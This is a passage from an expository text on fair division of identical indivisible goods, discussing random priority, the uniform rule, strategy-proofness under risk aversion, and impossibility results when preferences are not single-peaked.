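| 4 hours | 1 or 2 hours, equally likely | 0, 1, 3 or 4 hours, with chances 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 |

Random priority may give the first worker nothing even though she asks for only one hour. Replacing no-envy with anonymity therefore allows rules that few people would call fair.

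*Strategy-proof Probabilistic Rules for the Division Problem of Identical Indivisible Goods* (Morimoto, 2019) describes all the efficient and strategy-proof rules for this problem. Each is a lottery over deterministic rules that are efficient but need not be strategy-proof themselves. In a shortage, an agent's chance of getting any given amount below her ideal must be the same as if she had asked for the whole supply. Asking for less therefore keeps her from getting more than she wants, but doesn't otherwise improve her chances. A corresponding condition applies in a surplus.

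The choice narrows again if people dislike risk. Suppose that people judge lotteries by expected utility, and that each extra unit adds less to a person's utility than the one before. For example, two people share 2 units, and each person's utility is 0 for no units, 1 for one unit and 1.5 for two. If a coin toss decides who gets both units, each person has an expected utility of 0.75. If they take one unit each, both have a utility of 1. In general, an efficient lottery never leaves anyone uncertain between amounts more than one unit apart. Random priority is therefore inefficient in the overtime example, because the second worker gets either 0 or 3 hours.

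Because efficiency limits each person's lottery to two neighbouring amounts, her average determines the whole lottery. An average of 1.5 hours, for instance, means an even chance of 1 or 2 hours. Ehlers and Klaus use this to reduce the problem to dividing a continuous good, where Ching's theorem applies. So if people are risk-averse, the randomised uniform rules are the only efficient and strategy-proof rules that treat equals equally.

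Kureishi and Mizukami (2007), in *Equal probability for the best and the assignment of identical indivisible objects*, replace equal treatment with a condition that makes sense only for lotteries. For each person, they consider the best amount she has any chance of getting. Two people with the same utilities must have such an amount in common and the same chance of getting it. Hatsumi and Serizawa show that the uniform rule also prevents any group from misreporting in a way that benefits all its members.

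### When preferences have more than one peak

The uniform rule depends on single-peakedness much more than random priority does. Random priority is strategy-proof for distinct objects however people rank them, but the uniform rule can fail to be strategy-proof when preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose the third worker still likes 4 hours best but prefers 1 hour to 2, perhaps because she loses a benefit if she works more than one hour and fewer than four. With 5 hours to divide and ideals of 1, 3 and 4, the uniform rule gives her 2 hours. If she reports an ideal of 1 instead, the ideals add up to exactly 5, and she gets 1 hour, which she prefers. The second worker also gains, since she now gets her ideal of 3 hours, and the first still gets 1, so the allocation under honest reports was inefficient.

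Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that if people can have any preferences with a single best amount of a divisible good, no rule is efficient and strategy-proof while guaranteeing everyone an amount at least as good as an equal share. As an example of such preferences, they describe farmers who lose a subsidy if their use of irrigation water falls within a certain range.

The proof starts with two people. One person's share determines the other's, so the two face a group choice problem: choosing a single point on a line. Without single-peakedness, an efficient and strategy-proof rule for that problem is a dictatorship, and the dictator may leave the other person with less than an equal share. To extend the result to larger groups, the proof adds people whose ideal is exactly an equal share. Under the guarantee, they receive that share, and the others face the same problem with what remains.

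The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leads to the same conclusion when two people divide two or more whole units, they may rank the amounts in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance. Allowing a lottery helps only a little, because Gibbard showed in 1977 that the only efficient and strategy-proof rules then draw lots to decide who gets to choose.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio also look for rules that work if people lie only when the benefit is obvious from the best and worst possible outcomes. Even under this weaker requirement, an efficient rule for two people that depends only on each person's ideal amount is still a dictatorship.

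They find many rules once they require only that everyone get her ideal when the ideals add up exactly to the supply. Under one such rule, if a group's ideals add up to the group's equal share of the supply, its members get their ideals and everybody else gets an equal share. If three farmers have 6 units of water and want 1, 3 and 5, the first two want 4 units between them, which is their equal share. They get 1 and 3, and the third farmer gets 2.
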